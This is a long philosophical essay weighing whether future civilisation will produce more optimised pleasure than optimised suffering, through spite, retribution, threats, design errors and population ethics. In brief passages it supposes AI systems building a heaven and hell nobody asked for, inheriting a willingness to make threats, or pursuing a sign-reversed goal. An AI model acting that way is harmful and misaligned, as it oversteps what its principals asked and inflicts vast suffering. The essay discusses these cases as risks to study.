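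Destroying money was free in that experiment, but Abbink and Herrmann later ran a single-round version in which it cost the destroyer a fifth of the damage. About 26% still destroyed money in the hidden version, compared with 10% in the open one. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) reports an older experiment in which most participants gave up some of their own money to destroy other people's. But the experimenters had given some players undeserved gifts, and many of those who destroyed money seemed to be reacting to the unfairness.

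Much of the destruction in these games comes from fear. In Abbink and Herrmann's hidden version, 56% of those who destroyed money expected their partner to do the same to them. Abbink and de Haan tested this motive by letting players pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to strike back. The destruction rate was 78% when both players had this option and zero when only one did. In a similar experiment by Simunovic and colleagues, about half of the players struck first when both could strike, but only 4% did when the other player could not. Most of those who had struck first switched to defending themselves once they had a way to do so.

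Other one-sided experiments have found more spite. Kessler and colleagues reported that 15.5% of players destroyed the money of someone who couldn't retaliate. Chowdhury and colleagues found a rate of about 11% in an online experiment with more than 400 Americans, where destruction cost nothing. So perhaps up to one person in ten will harm a stranger when doing so is free and they have nothing to fear. Some of them may just be bored, since Müller and colleagues found much less destruction when participants had something else to do.

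These results don't show that a tenth of humanity is sadistic, because the victim loses only a small amount of money, and someone who destroys it out of curiosity might be appalled by the idea of torturing anyone. The same person can also be both destructive and generous. When Prediger and colleagues ran the game with livestock herders in Namibia, 16% of those who destroyed money also contributed more than the median to a shared fund in another game.

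In experiments, how often people act on spite depends on the conditions. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, a pair of meta-analyses by Karakostas and colleagues covering 95 studies and 24,086 participants, finds less antisocial behaviour when others are watching and when people consider the procedure fair. Bauer and colleagues, who tested more than 10,000 people, found that destruction rose from about 4% to 13% when people decided in groups that hid who was responsible. A ruler whom nobody could remove would have even less reason than these participants to fear accountability. Mild spite that has little effect in a society with laws could matter more in someone with absolute power.

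### Suffering as deserved punishment

Retributivists believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself. Most people's intuitions about punishment are partly retributive, but most want severe punishment only for a few serious wrongdoers and don't want it to last for ever. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that fanatics may abandon both limits. It defines fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means, including extreme violence.

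Someone who builds a hell for sinners wants them to suffer for its own sake but doesn't think she is doing anything bad. She is a valuable optimiser by her own standards but a disvaluable one on the welfare-based view behind premise 1, because suffering makes the world worse whoever suffers. So MacAskill may be right that very few people pursue bad things because they are bad, but more people than that may want suffering for its own sake.

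The post reports a survey of adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The researchers asked respondents whether they agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They also asked how long the most evil people should experience unbearable pain, and what share of humanity deserves such pain forever. The researchers counted respondents as "consistent and concerning" if they agreed that we should create hell, chose "forever" for the duration, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved such pain forever.

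Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19% to 25% in China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. When the researchers replaced the statement about hell with one saying that respondents would themselves set up endless, unbearable pain for those who deserve it, the shares were 7% to 11% in the first three countries and 16% to 23% in the other three. Wanting to create hell correlated with sadism (0.25) and with measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

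Online surveys about such abstract questions are unreliable. Of the 3,082 people who took part, the researchers kept only 1,084, excluding the rest for reasons such as failing attention checks or giving inconsistent answers. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the results, though. Someone who clicked at random would have a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing with the statement about hell and a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "forever", so they would meet all the conditions only about 4% of the time. A more serious worry is that people may express anger in a questionnaire without meaning to act on it. The samples were also not representative of their countries, and the translated questions may have differed slightly in meaning.

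*How Belief In Pure Evil Relates to Perceptions and Punishment* (Webster, 2026) suggests how this attitude might work. Among 197 American students, those who believed more strongly in pure evil wanted harsher punishment for a mass shooter. They also tended to see him as less human and to want retribution more, and these two tendencies statistically explained the link between belief in pure evil and harsher punishment. The study is small and correlational, but the pattern resembles the fanatic's view of an evil "them".

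Believing in hell also doesn't imply wanting to build one. According to the post on fanaticism, no serious theologian is known to have proposed creating a technological hell, and most would probably regard the idea as blasphemous, since Christianity and Islam reserve that judgment for God. Many Christians hope that everyone will eventually be saved or think that the damned simply cease to exist, and Sufi Islam emphasises mercy. The danger would come from fanatics who misread their scriptures or wanted to make them come true. Some believers have already tried to fulfil prophecies. The Islamic State, for example, fought for the Syrian town of Dabiq partly because of a tradition that an apocalyptic battle would take place there. Secular fanatics could similarly justify eternal punishment for "traitors" or "counterrevolutionaries".

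The history of atrocities gives indirect evidence. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that fanatical actors were responsible for 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 and that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities. These estimates rest on the authors' own classification of the events, and they say that they are not historians. Most of these killings were also at least partly a means to land, security or a purer society. A commenter objected that the Mongols killed on a vast scale to build an empire, without thinking their enemies evil. The reply was that a mere conqueror has no reason to make anyone suffer for ever. If that is right, conquerors may have been as deadly as fanatics in the past but would be less likely to create dolorium.

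The number of people to punish also limits how much suffering a retributivist would create. A retributivist has no obvious reason to create sinners in order to punish them, whereas an altruist who values happy lives can always create more of them. If a society punished 1% of its members and spent the same resources on each member, the punishments would use 1% of its resources. That is ten times the share devoted to disvalue in the earlier worked example. At that share, the average value in the example would fall from 18.0 to about 9 if the punishments were as bad per unit as dolorium. But if such societies controlled only 1% of settled space, their punishments would use 0.01% of all resources. The total value would then barely change, though the number of victims could still be astronomical.

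Punishers might fail to gain even that much. Fanatical regimes control only a small part of the world economy today. They drive away talented people, and their certainty leads them to misjudge their enemies, as Hitler did. But the post points out that other powers may be unable or unwilling to intervene against a regime that can defend itself. North Korea, for instance, has a tiny economy but can threaten enough damage to deter an invasion. Learning and reflection may not help much either, because fanatics resist both and could ask loyal AI systems to confirm what they already believe.

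### Threats

An agent who doesn't care about suffering can still use it to pressure someone who does. Suppose altruists own 100 units of resources, which they will turn into hedonium worth 1 per unit. A rival that wants only paperclips demands 10 of those units and threatens to turn 20 of its own into dolorium, worth −1 per unit, if the altruists refuse.

| What happens | Total value for the altruists | Change in the rival's resources |
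|---|---|---|
| The altruists pay | 90 | +10 |
| They refuse and the rival backs down | 100 | 0 |
| They refuse and the rival carries out its threat | 80 | −20 |

The altruists do better by giving in if they think the rival is more than 50% likely to carry out the threat. But once they have refused, the rival only loses by carrying it out. A rational rival that cared only about paperclips would back down, and altruists who knew this would never give in. The threat can therefore work only if the rival has a reputation to protect or can commit itself in advance, for example by building a machine that automatically makes dolorium if the altruists refuse.

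If the rival binds itself to carry out its threat, it gains 10 units when the altruists give in and loses 20 when they don't, so it gains on average only if the probability that they give in is above two-thirds. The altruists can protect themselves by committing never to give in. If the rival knows about this commitment, it can only lose resources by making a threat.

Suppose that the altruists have a suffering-focused view and think a unit of dolorium is ten times as bad as a unit of hedonium is good. The rival can then apply the same pressure by threatening to make just 2 units of dolorium. Since it risks only 2 units to gain 10, the threat is worth making if the probability that the altruists give in is above one-sixth. People who care most about preventing suffering are therefore the easiest to threaten, unless they can convince others that they will never give in.

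Threats create dolorium only when they fail and agents carry them out. When a threat succeeds, the altruists just lose resources they would have used for good. In the worst case, altruists commit to refusing threats and rivals commit to making them before either side learns what the other has done.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz list strategic reasons alongside altruism and sadism as possible motives for creating minds optimised for extreme welfare or misery. They are fairly optimistic about conflict in general, because compromise usually benefits everyone involved and they expect future agents to have good ways of reaching it. This reasoning applies well to threats that are carried out, which leave everyone worse off. In the example, both sides end up 20 units worse off than if nobody had made the threat. The reasoning applies less well to threats that succeed, because the rival gains 10 units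 by making the threat. The rival would have little reason to join an agreement banning extortion unless it feared being extorted itself or expected its targets to refuse.

The commenter under *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* expected the amounts of hedonium and dolorium to rise and fall together because of such threats. If nobody powerful cares about pleasure and pain, threats of "supertorture" are useless, but nobody will make much hedonium either. Threats work only if there are altruists rich enough to be worth extorting, whereas side effects would be worst where altruists are few.

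A reply to the commenter asked whether threats of extreme torture would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. A rival could offer to make hedonium in return for something it wants. A promise uses its maker's resources when the other side accepts, while a threat uses them when the other side refuses. In the example, the rival couldn't profitably sell hedonium for resources, because the altruists could use those resources to make just as much themselves. A deal would need something that the two sides value differently. For instance, the altruists might give up a region that the rival wants for strategic reasons in exchange for hedonium somewhere else.

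Where such deals are possible, promises should produce more hedonium than threats produce dolorium, because an accepted promise creates hedonium if the maker keeps its word, whereas a successful threat leaves dolorium unmade. Altruists would also have no reason to refuse good offers on principle, and their neighbours would have no reason to prevent these deals. This is a good objection to the idea that bargaining mostly leads to suffering, but it doesn't show that threats would be rare, since an agent could both trade with its neighbours and threaten them.

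Some agents would be better at threatening than at trading. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that people believe fanatics' threats more readily than their promises, since fanatics who think you are evil are more likely to hurt you than to reward you for helping them. Nazi Germany, for example, broke its non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union within two years. Althaus and Baumann also think that malevolent people are less reluctant to make threats, citing a study in which people with dark traits were more likely to threaten punishment at work. They worry that AI systems could inherit this willingness to make threats from the people who control them.

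### Errors

Designers could also make a mistake while trying to give a powerful AI system a good goal. A goal picked at random would almost certainly be orthogonal to ours. But if designers carefully made a goal similar to ours and a programming error reversed its sign, the system would try to minimise everything it should maximise.

The more accurately the designers describe what matters, the worse such a reversal would be. A reversed paperclip maximiser would only try to get rid of paperclips. A system with a detailed model of pleasure and pain but the wrong sign could make dolorium as efficiently as its designers had hoped it would make hedonium.

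However, not every sign error would lead a system to produce suffering on a large scale. Suppose a system is meant to maximise total welfare, the number of minds multiplied by their average welfare. If the error reverses the whole product, the system will create as many miserable minds as it can. If it reverses only the preference for more minds, the system will create as few as possible, which would lose most of the future's value but cause little suffering.

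Sign errors should also be unusually easy to notice. A weak early version with a reversed goal would do the opposite of what its designers wanted, so they could correct it before building a stronger one. The danger is greatest if the error enters after testing, or if the first system to contain it is already too powerful to switch off. We don't know how often that would happen, but the break-even rate is one in 41. If one in 41 altruistic projects of equal size had its goal reversed, that alone would reduce the ratio of good-directed to harm-directed resources to 40 to 1.

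Near misses are harder to notice because the AI system gets nearly everything right. Brian Tomasik has argued that a system with values close to human ones could cause more suffering than one with completely alien values. A paperclip maximiser has no use for conscious minds except as tools. A system that values conscious human-like life, but fails to understand that agony is bad, might fill galaxies with people who suffer. A system that prevented death regardless of the consequences could keep people alive in terrible pain.

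By the definitions used here, the suffering in these cases is a side effect, since the system isn't trying to cause it. But unlike a farmer or factory owner, the system would use most of its resources to create or preserve minds, so it could cause far more suffering than ordinary side effects would. It would probably still cause less suffering per unit of resources than dolorium, because nobody would have designed those minds to suffer as much as possible.

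An AI system could also produce bad outcomes by trying to please the person it serves. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a hypothetical superhuman AI system that serves a religious fanatic and tries to make the world match his beliefs. Because he believes in heaven and hell, the system builds both, though he asked for neither. This scenario requires a speculative fault in the system, but belief in heaven and hell is already common. Althaus and Baumann suggest that AI systems could also become dangerous without anyone intending it if they are trained by competing with each other. Psychopathy and sadism presumably evolved because they were sometimes useful, and such training might produce similar traits for the same reason. Trainers could make this less likely by rewarding cooperation.

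### How far these routes depend on rare motives

A ruler could fill galaxies with suffering for pleasure, but this motive is the rarest of all. Mild spite is fairly common, but hardly any known person has clearly wanted as much suffering as possible. The intention asymmetry is a good reason to expect little dolorium from this source, although one such person with permanent power could still do immense harm.

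It is less clear that the motive for punishment is rare. If the survey is even roughly right, millions of people would say that some people deserve endless agony. Few people seem willing to cause it, but technology could make causing it much easier.

Threats and errors don't require anyone to have cruel motives. A threat needs only an agent that wants resources and can commit to carrying it out, and a victim who cares about suffering. A sign error or near miss can begin with people with excellent intentions. Threats and errors also become more likely as altruists gain influence, because there are more people worth threatening and more attempts to build systems with good goals. So even if altruists vastly outnumber sadists, the ratio of hedonium to dolorium may be much lower than the ratio of altruists to sadists, and adding altruists would not raise it much unless they also became better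 at resisting threats and avoiding mistakes.

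## Whether the worst outcomes are as bad as the best are good

To say whether the future is good on balance, we would need to know how much hedonium and dolorium to expect, and how bad dolorium is compared with how good hedonium is. Premise 4 of the optimistic argument assumes that the difference between dolorium's badness and hedonium's goodness is smaller than the advantage in resources.

That assumption involves both a factual question, whether matter can produce pleasure as efficiently as pain, and a moral one, how much equal amounts of each should count. Shulman suggested distinguishing traditional utilitarians from "negative-biased" ones by the trades they would make between hedonium and dolorium. Knutsson (2017) objects that if two people disagreed about such a trade, their choices would not show whether they weigh suffering differently or disagree about energy efficiency.

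### The break-even point

Suppose agents devote *G* units of resources to creating pleasure and *B* units to creating pain. As before, *H* and *D* are the pleasure and pain that a unit of resources yields when someone optimises it. Let *w* be the number of units of pleasure it takes to balance one unit of pain. Ignoring side effects, the total value is

*G* × *H* − *w* × *B* × *D*

and it is positive if

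*G*/*B* > *w* × *D*/*H*

The right-hand side is the exchange rate between equal quantities of resources. Some people build the moral weight into their unit of pain. In that case *w* equals 1, and the ratio of good-directed to harm-directed resources has to exceed *D*/*H*.

If *H* = *D* and *w* = 1, any surplus of hedonium makes the total positive. Shulman concludes that "even quite weak benevolence" could make it positive, and so could the selfish hedonism of people who turn themselves into hedonium.

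In the worked example, agents devote 2% of resources to value and 0.1% to disvalue, so the break-even exchange rate without side effects is 20. Side effects cancel nearly one of the 20 units of value, lowering the break-even rate to about 19. Two moderate differences between pain and pleasure can together make the total negative. If dolorium yields five times as much pain as hedonium yields pleasure, and a unit of pain also counts five times as much as a unit of pleasure, the exchange rate is 25 and the total falls to about −6.

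The next table keeps the share devoted to value at 2% and varies the share devoted to disvalue. The ratios are 10 to 1 (DiGiovanni's upper limit), 20 to 1 (the worked example), and 40 to 1 (Brauner and Grosse-Holz's assumption).

| Exchange rate | Total at 10 to 1 | Total at 20 to 1 | Total at 40 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 14.0 | 16.5 |
| 15 | −11.0 | 4.0 | 11.5 |
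| 30 | −41.0 | −11.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | −181.0 | −81.0 | −31.0 |

### Why pain is so strong in animals

Shulman expects *H* and *D* to be equal "by symmetry". If a feeling counts only when a mind can reflect on it, remember it and act on it, then pleasure and pain need much the same machinery. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* objects that Shulman never justifies the appeal to symmetry. This is a little harsh, because the shared machinery is a reason to expect pleasure and pain to need similar resources. But that reason covers only the resources used for reflection, memory and decisions. Pleasure itself might still take more or fewer resources to produce than pain.

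In the animals we know, pain seems stronger than pleasure. Shulman's explanation is that an animal loses far more reproductive success by dying than it gains from a single sexual encounter, so the pain of a deadly injury may well exceed the pleasure of an orgasm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz credit him with two further explanations. The first is that animals cut painful events short and prolong pleasant ones, so pain has to be more intense to teach the same lesson in less time. The second is that pleasure has to be protected against abuse, since an animal that never tired of eating would go on long after it had enough calories. Relief from pain is harder to abuse, because the animal would already have to be in lasting pain and then find something, such as a plant, that relieves it.

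Christiano develops this last idea by imagining an artificial agent trained with rewards and penalties. If the trainer penalises a harmless action by mistake, the agent avoids it and usually loses little, but if the trainer rewards a useless action by mistake, the agent seeks it out and repeats it endlessly. Evolution had to correct such mistaken rewards repeatedly, and boredom and our distaste for meaningless pleasures may be among the results. Nothing similar made extreme suffering hard to create. The argument assumes that an agent that avoids one action usually has other ways to do well. Where only one action leads to a large reward, the agent also loses a lot if that action is penalised by mistake.

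Christiano thinks great happiness is hard to create but not impossible. He concedes that evolution may have found a limit on pleasure that applies to every possible mind, in which case no outcome could be as good as the worst is bad. He thinks this is unlikely because evolution only needed a limit that our ancestors couldn't overcome, and future engineers will be much more capable.

Shulman regards the evolutionary record as irrelevant to hedonium, because its designer would set pleasure to the maximum instead of rationing it to guide an organism. If he is right, our experience gives us little reason to think that *D* is larger than *H*. But it doesn't follow that they are equal. If we set aside the only evidence about whether pleasure or pain takes more resources to produce, we should be unsure whether *D*/*H* is above or below 1.

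The Center for Reducing Suffering examines the premises of the evolutionary explanation one by one. It accepts that a single loss usually reduces reproductive success more than a single gain increases it. A ruler can have hundreds of children, but only through many separate successes, while one death prevents all the later ones.

It raises more doubts about whether evolution motivates us with pleasure at all. Perhaps hunger, lust and fear are all cravings we want to be rid of, and what we call pleasure is relief. Some Epicureans held that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone. On such a view, a perfectly undisturbed mind is already as well off as any mind could be. Hedonium would then contain nothing that a contented person lacks, and if contentment is also no better than not existing, *H* is zero and the exchange rate is infinite. A difficulty for this view is that some ordinary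 delights, such as an unexpected joke or a smell of pine, seem to arrive without any earlier craving. Its defenders can reply that these delights relieve a mild restlessness we hadn't noticed, but this is hard to test.

The Center for Reducing Suffering also argues that competition could keep intense suffering useful in future minds, as it was in animals. This is a reason to expect worse side effects, but it does not affect *D*/*H*, because dolorium and hedonium don't have to do useful work.

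### Whether good states are harder to build

In a comment on Shulman's post, Gwern offered an argument that does not depend on evolution. Far more arrangements of matter kill an organism than keep it healthy, so perhaps far more arrangements of a mind are painful than pleasant. Pleasant states would then have lower entropy than painful ones and take more work to create and maintain. Gwern also pointed out that stimulating a few peripheral nerves is enough to cause horrific pain, whereas pleasure is difficult to induce.

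Shulman replied that this confuses the state of the body with the feeling that represents it. A healthy body does have lower entropy than a damaged one, and evolution gave animals pain to signal damage. The wiring for this could be simple because pressure and heat occur at a particular place on the body, while most good things are harder to detect. But an artificial mind need not associate pain with damage. Its designer could connect bliss to any state, including one that is easy to maintain.

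This seems right if only feelings matter. But if a mind cares about the outside world and has accurate information about it, satisfying that mind requires arranging the world as it wishes, and any world we would care about takes a good deal of order. The objection is therefore more serious for people who think that welfare requires real achievement or true beliefs. They could avoid it by creating minds whose wishes are very easy to satisfy, but many of these people would deny that satisfying such wishes is worth much. The gap grows wider if the best life also needs several different goods at once, as the complexity of value implies.

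Knutsson adds that even if *H* and *D* are equal, hardware for pain could be easier to build, or take fewer resources, than hardware for pleasure, because *H* and *D* measure only what finished hardware yields. A difference in how hard the software is to invent would matter little, since a civilisation would need to invent it only once and could then copy it across a galaxy with almost no further effort. A difference in the resources needed to manufacture each unit would matter more, because it would apply everywhere. But if hedonium needed a design that nobody ever found, it could not be built, however high its theoretical yield.

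He also asks who would have optimised the hardware, and whether "optimised" means the best that physics allows or the best that anyone is likely to achieve. Shulman's argument concerns the physical limit, but the expected value of the future depends on what agents will build, and altruists could fall short of the limit by more than sadists do.

### Comparing pleasure and pain without a common unit

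Shulman thinks the symmetry holds if we measure pleasure and pain by the choices agents make or by the number of neuron-equivalents. Knutsson cannot see how either measure would support it. To count the neuron-equivalents behind equal amounts of pleasure and pain, we first have to know which amounts are equal. We can observe only the choices of humans and other animals, and Shulman himself argues that evolution has skewed what they feel.

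Without a common unit, the sign of the expected value can also depend on which unit is chosen, even with the same beliefs. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that *D* is ten times *H* and that *D* is a tenth of *H*. If she measures everything in units of what hedonium yields, then *H* is 1 and the expected value of *D* is (10 + 0.1)/2, or 5.05. If she measures everything in units of what dolorium yields, then *D* is 1 and the expected value of *H* is 5.05. With three times as many resources going to hedonium as to dolorium, the total is 3 − 5.05 = −2.05 in the first case and 3 × 5.05 − 1 = 14.15 in the second. She could resolve this by using a unit that stays the same under both hypotheses, such as a particular human pleasure and a human pain of equal strength, but Knutsson doubts that any two experiences have equal strength.

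Even with equal yields, hedonium and dolorium could differ in intensity, since hedonium might consist of many mild pleasures and dolorium of fewer but more terrible pains. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that disvalue-optimised minds might suffer especially intensely, and that many people consider suffering more important to prevent the worse it gets. Someone who weights suffering this way could accept *H* = *D* and still use a large *w* for dolorium.

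### How much equal amounts should count

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that the worst possible world is much worse than the best possible world is good. He still expects the future to have positive value overall because he considers a near-perfect future far more likely than its opposite. On his view, then, the difference in probability (premise 3) must be large enough to outweigh an exchange rate well above 1.

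The philosopher Thomas Hurka supports such an asymmetry by comparing two imaginary worlds, one with only intense, mindless pleasure and the other with only equally intense pain. The first seems at best mildly good, and the second seems terrible. A hedonist can reply that the word "mindless" influences our reaction by reminding us that the first world also lacks goods such as friendship and understanding. Their absence makes the pleasant world disappointing but hardly changes our view of the painful one. On this reply, we can infer from the comparison that pleasure is not the only good, but not how bad pain is compared with the best life overall.

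If things other than welfare are good in themselves, they might favour the best worlds. In the 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill suggested that there may be more such goods than there are things, apart from negative welfare, that are bad in themselves. Some people think that knowledge is good in itself, but it is harder to believe that a false belief is bad in itself. Complexity and the mere existence of consciousness have no obvious opposites either. However, MacAskill is sceptical that such goods exist, and not everyone who believes in them is more optimistic as a result. He cites Robert Nozick, who thought that humanity had lost its claim to continue because of atrocities such as the Holocaust.

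Many suffering-focused views also imply that the exchange rate between suffering and pleasure varies with intensity. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding argues that imposing extreme suffering for the sake of extreme pleasure is far worse than imposing a very unpleasant experience for the sake of a very pleasant one. We may be willing to trade a headache for a good party at a modest rate, but on Vinding's principle we cannot apply that rate to torture and ecstasy. Since dolorium and hedonium lie at or beyond the limits of human experience, we may learn very little from everyday choices about the exchange rate between them.

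A *lexical* view goes further and holds that some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it, just as a word starting with B comes after every word starting with A in a dictionary, whatever its later letters are. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* considers whether one would accept the worst conceivable torture in return for some amount of happiness, however great or long-lasting. Someone who refuses needn't hold a lexical view, because she may believe that a perfectly rational and self-interested hedonist would accept, and that only her fear stops her.

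### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

DiGiovanni's case for giving suffering special weight starts from a problem in population ethics. Derek Parfit noticed that on a total view, for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. In the Very Repugnant Conclusion, the better population also includes a large number of people who do nothing but suffer.

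Suppose the first world contains 10 billion people, each with a welfare of +100, for a total of +1 trillion. The second world contains 100 billion people at −100, who contribute −10 trillion, and 200 trillion people at +0.1, who contribute +20 trillion. Its total is +10 trillion, so it counts as ten times as good as the first.

A moderate weight on suffering doesn't prevent this. If each unit of suffering counts ten times as much, the tortured people contribute −100 trillion, but ten times as many barely good lives would contribute +200 trillion. DiGiovanni therefore thinks we have reason to adopt a stronger view. He proposes the Perfection Dominance Principle: a world where everyone's life has arbitrarily great value and nobody suffers is never worse than a world where arbitrarily many beings experience nothing but arbitrarily great disvalue, whoever else lives there.

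The principle is plausible when the lives that are supposed to outweigh the torture are barely good, but it is much easier to doubt when they are blissful. In that case it implies that a world with one blissful inhabitant is no worse than a world with 10³⁸ equally blissful inhabitants and ten billion in agony. Someone who rejects that implication could say that only excellent lives can outweigh torture. DiGiovanni replies that the problem remains, because the lives that outweigh the torture could contain extreme suffering along with slightly more extreme happiness, and so be barely good on balance.

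He considers an objection from the opposite direction, that if no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering, a huge number of pinpricks might also make a paradise bad overall. He answers that only sufficiently intense suffering is impossible to outweigh. This implies a threshold of intensity, and it is awkward to explain why happiness can outweigh agony just below it but not agony just above it.

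All these views have implications that are hard to accept. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that several principles of population ethics, each very difficult to deny, cannot all be true. DiGiovanni infers that we should be very uncertain between symmetrical and suffering-focused views. This conclusion is weaker than the Perfection Dominance Principle and seems safer, but it still challenges optimists who simply assume an exchange rate close to 1.

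### Mogensen's argument for a lexical view

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives a lexical view from premises that many people already hold. On this view, a tortured life can be so bad that adding even one such life makes the world worse, no matter how many good lives come with it or how good they are. Mogensen asks what we would have to give up to avoid this conclusion, and does not claim that we should accept it.

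There are two main premises:

- Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- Any number of good lives can be outweighed by enough bad lives, even if each of the bad lives is only just not worth living.

The argument also depends on three structural assumptions. Completeness means that, of any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity means that if population A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Separability means that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better.

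The proof first shows that one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Suppose instead that one tortured life were no worse than some number *k* of slightly bad lives. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be no worse than 2*k* slightly bad ones, three no worse than 3*k*, and ten billion no worse than ten billion times *k*, which contradicts the first premise.

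By the second premise, however many wonderful lives there are, enough slightly bad lives would outweigh them. A single tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives together, so it outweighs the wonderful lives too.

Mogensen thinks that giving up the structural assumptions is either too hard to accept or does little to avoid the conclusion. He cannot take rejecting transitivity seriously. Without separability, what happened to the ancient Egyptians might determine whether we should have children now. Completeness is easier to doubt, but a weaker version of the conclusion holds without it. On that version, it may take ten billion tortured lives to outweigh every possible good life. Newberry estimates the expected number of future people at 10²⁸, and ten billion is only a billionth of a billionth of that.

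Rejecting the first premise usually means accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones. Many people find this repugnant, but total utilitarians are already committed to it because they rank populations by total welfare. For them, Mogensen's argument shows what others must accept to avoid their view. One could instead hold that neither population is better and that they are not equally good. But given the other premises, it would still be no loss if all sentient life vanished today, provided that enough tortured lives lay ahead.

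A defender of the best futures can also reject the second premise by holding that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh them. Mogensen describes a theory of this kind, on which a life's welfare consists of two numbers, one for deep matters such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial pleasures and discomforts. We add up each number across people and compare the totals for deep matters first. A slightly bad life scores zero on deep matters, so even trillions of them cannot outweigh one excellent life. Torture presumably has a large negative score on deep matters, but enough excellent lives can outweigh that too, so the exchange rate between the best and the worst is still finite.

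This option also affects how we judge the present world. Ants alone number about 10,000 trillion, according to an estimate Mogensen cites. If their lives are slightly bad and the second premise is true, those lives together could easily outweigh everything good in human life. If the premise is false, an optimist can say that no number of slightly bad animal lives outweighs the best human ones.

### The case for weighing them equally

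The simplest argument for *w* = 1 is that a unit of pleasure and a unit of pain are equal amounts of the same kind of thing, so we need a reason to treat them differently. The Center for Reducing Suffering denies that they are the same kind of thing, because suffering is urgent for someone, while nobody is worse off because a happy being does not exist. It also points out that if happiness can always outweigh suffering, torturing some beings for the pleasure of others could be right.

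Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" describes such a case, in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Many people sympathise with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks that leaving makes more sense as a refusal to take part in wrongdoing than as a sign that no amount of happiness can outweigh the child's suffering, because leaving does nothing for the child. He changes the story so that the child lives in a distant country and the city does not use her, although rescuing her would still destroy it. In this version, he no longer finds it obvious that the city should be given up. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld reports that a similar change does not alter his own intuition.

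A defender of symmetry can therefore accept that we must not torture some people to please others, and explain this by a rule about how we may treat people. The Center for Reducing Suffering responds that we make the same trade without torturing anyone whenever we create happy beings with resources that could have prevented extreme suffering. This is a fair point against strict consequentialists, who make no basic distinction between doing harm and allowing it. But it only restates the disagreement about outcomes, since defenders of symmetry believe that enough happiness would justify the choice.

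Symmetrists also offer an explanation for why their view feels wrong. People show *scope neglect*, meaning their reactions hardly grow with the numbers involved. We can imagine one person in agony fairly vividly, but 10³⁸ blissful lives feel much the same as a million, so we are likely to underrate the bliss when we weigh it against the agony. This explanation works best when the numbers are lopsided. It does not explain why a world with equal numbers of ecstatic and tormented people would seem bad, since we would underrate both groups.

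In reply to a commenter who cared more about dolorium even if *H* = *D*, Shulman said that our lack of experience with extreme pleasure skews our intuitions. He expected that someone who had felt both extremes would give less priority to pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering has some evidence against this. DiGiovanni says that suffering still seems more important to him even when he compares it with happiness that is clearly more intense. The meditator Roger Thisdell reports many states of extraordinary bliss but denies that pleasure is something positive in its own right. These are only a few people with strong views on the matter, but we would not expect their reports if lack of pleasure alone explained the asymmetry. Most of us also have not experienced the worst suffering, so experiencing both extremes might lead us to give pain more priority instead of less.

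Bias could work in the other direction too. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks humans have an "existence bias", an evolved tendency to do almost anything to stay alive. People with this bias would welcome a theory that happiness makes up for suffering. DiGiovanni adds that most of the pleasures for which we accept pain also relieve or prevent other pains, so we may mistake the value of that relief for a positive value in the pleasures themselves. Listing biases doesn't show which is largest, and each side can always find another.

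Shulman sees no problem with the idea of pleasures so intense that experiencing them together with great pains would be satisfying on balance. The Center for Reducing Suffering asks who would be satisfied, since some people in extreme pain say that nothing could ever compensate for it. Not creating hedonium, by contrast, overrides nobody's wishes. But a mind in extreme bliss might say with equal conviction that its experience was worth any amount of suffering. If we distrust that claim because the mind is in no state to judge, we also have some reason to distrust the claim of a person in agony.

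### If no ratio is enough

On a lexical view, *w* is infinite for the worst suffering, so no amount of hedonium can make the total positive if any dolorium exists. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that settling space may look undesirable on strongly suffering-focused views, even if the future has a much better balance of good and bad than the present.

If one tortured life outweighs any amount of bliss, as lexical views hold, then it seems that even a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of one tortured life should outweigh a guarantee of a trillion blissful lives. Defenders can reply that tiny probabilities are a general problem, and that we should judge the lexical view by cases in which the torture is certain. But anyone who applies the view to the long-run future will also need an answer to that general problem, since nobody can reduce the probability of torture to zero.

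Many people reject lexical views because they seem to make human extinction desirable. Mogensen gives two reasons why that implication doesn't follow immediately. One could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that it may never occur, though a future containing dolorium would very probably cross any threshold. More importantly, his conclusion ranks populations without implying what anyone ought to do. We may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that do not depend on how good the future population would be.

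Even someone who cares only about preventing the worst suffering has to compare what would happen with and without humans. That comparison depends on whether humans would prevent more extreme suffering than they caused, not on how much happiness the future contains.

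## Whether agents who aim at the good would reach the best outcomes

The four-premise argument assumes that everyone who tries to create value succeeds. But an altruist who is mistaken about what is valuable could fill a galaxy with something worth very little. A sadist seems less likely to fail this way, because agony is easier to recognise than the best possible life.

### Complex value and simple disvalue

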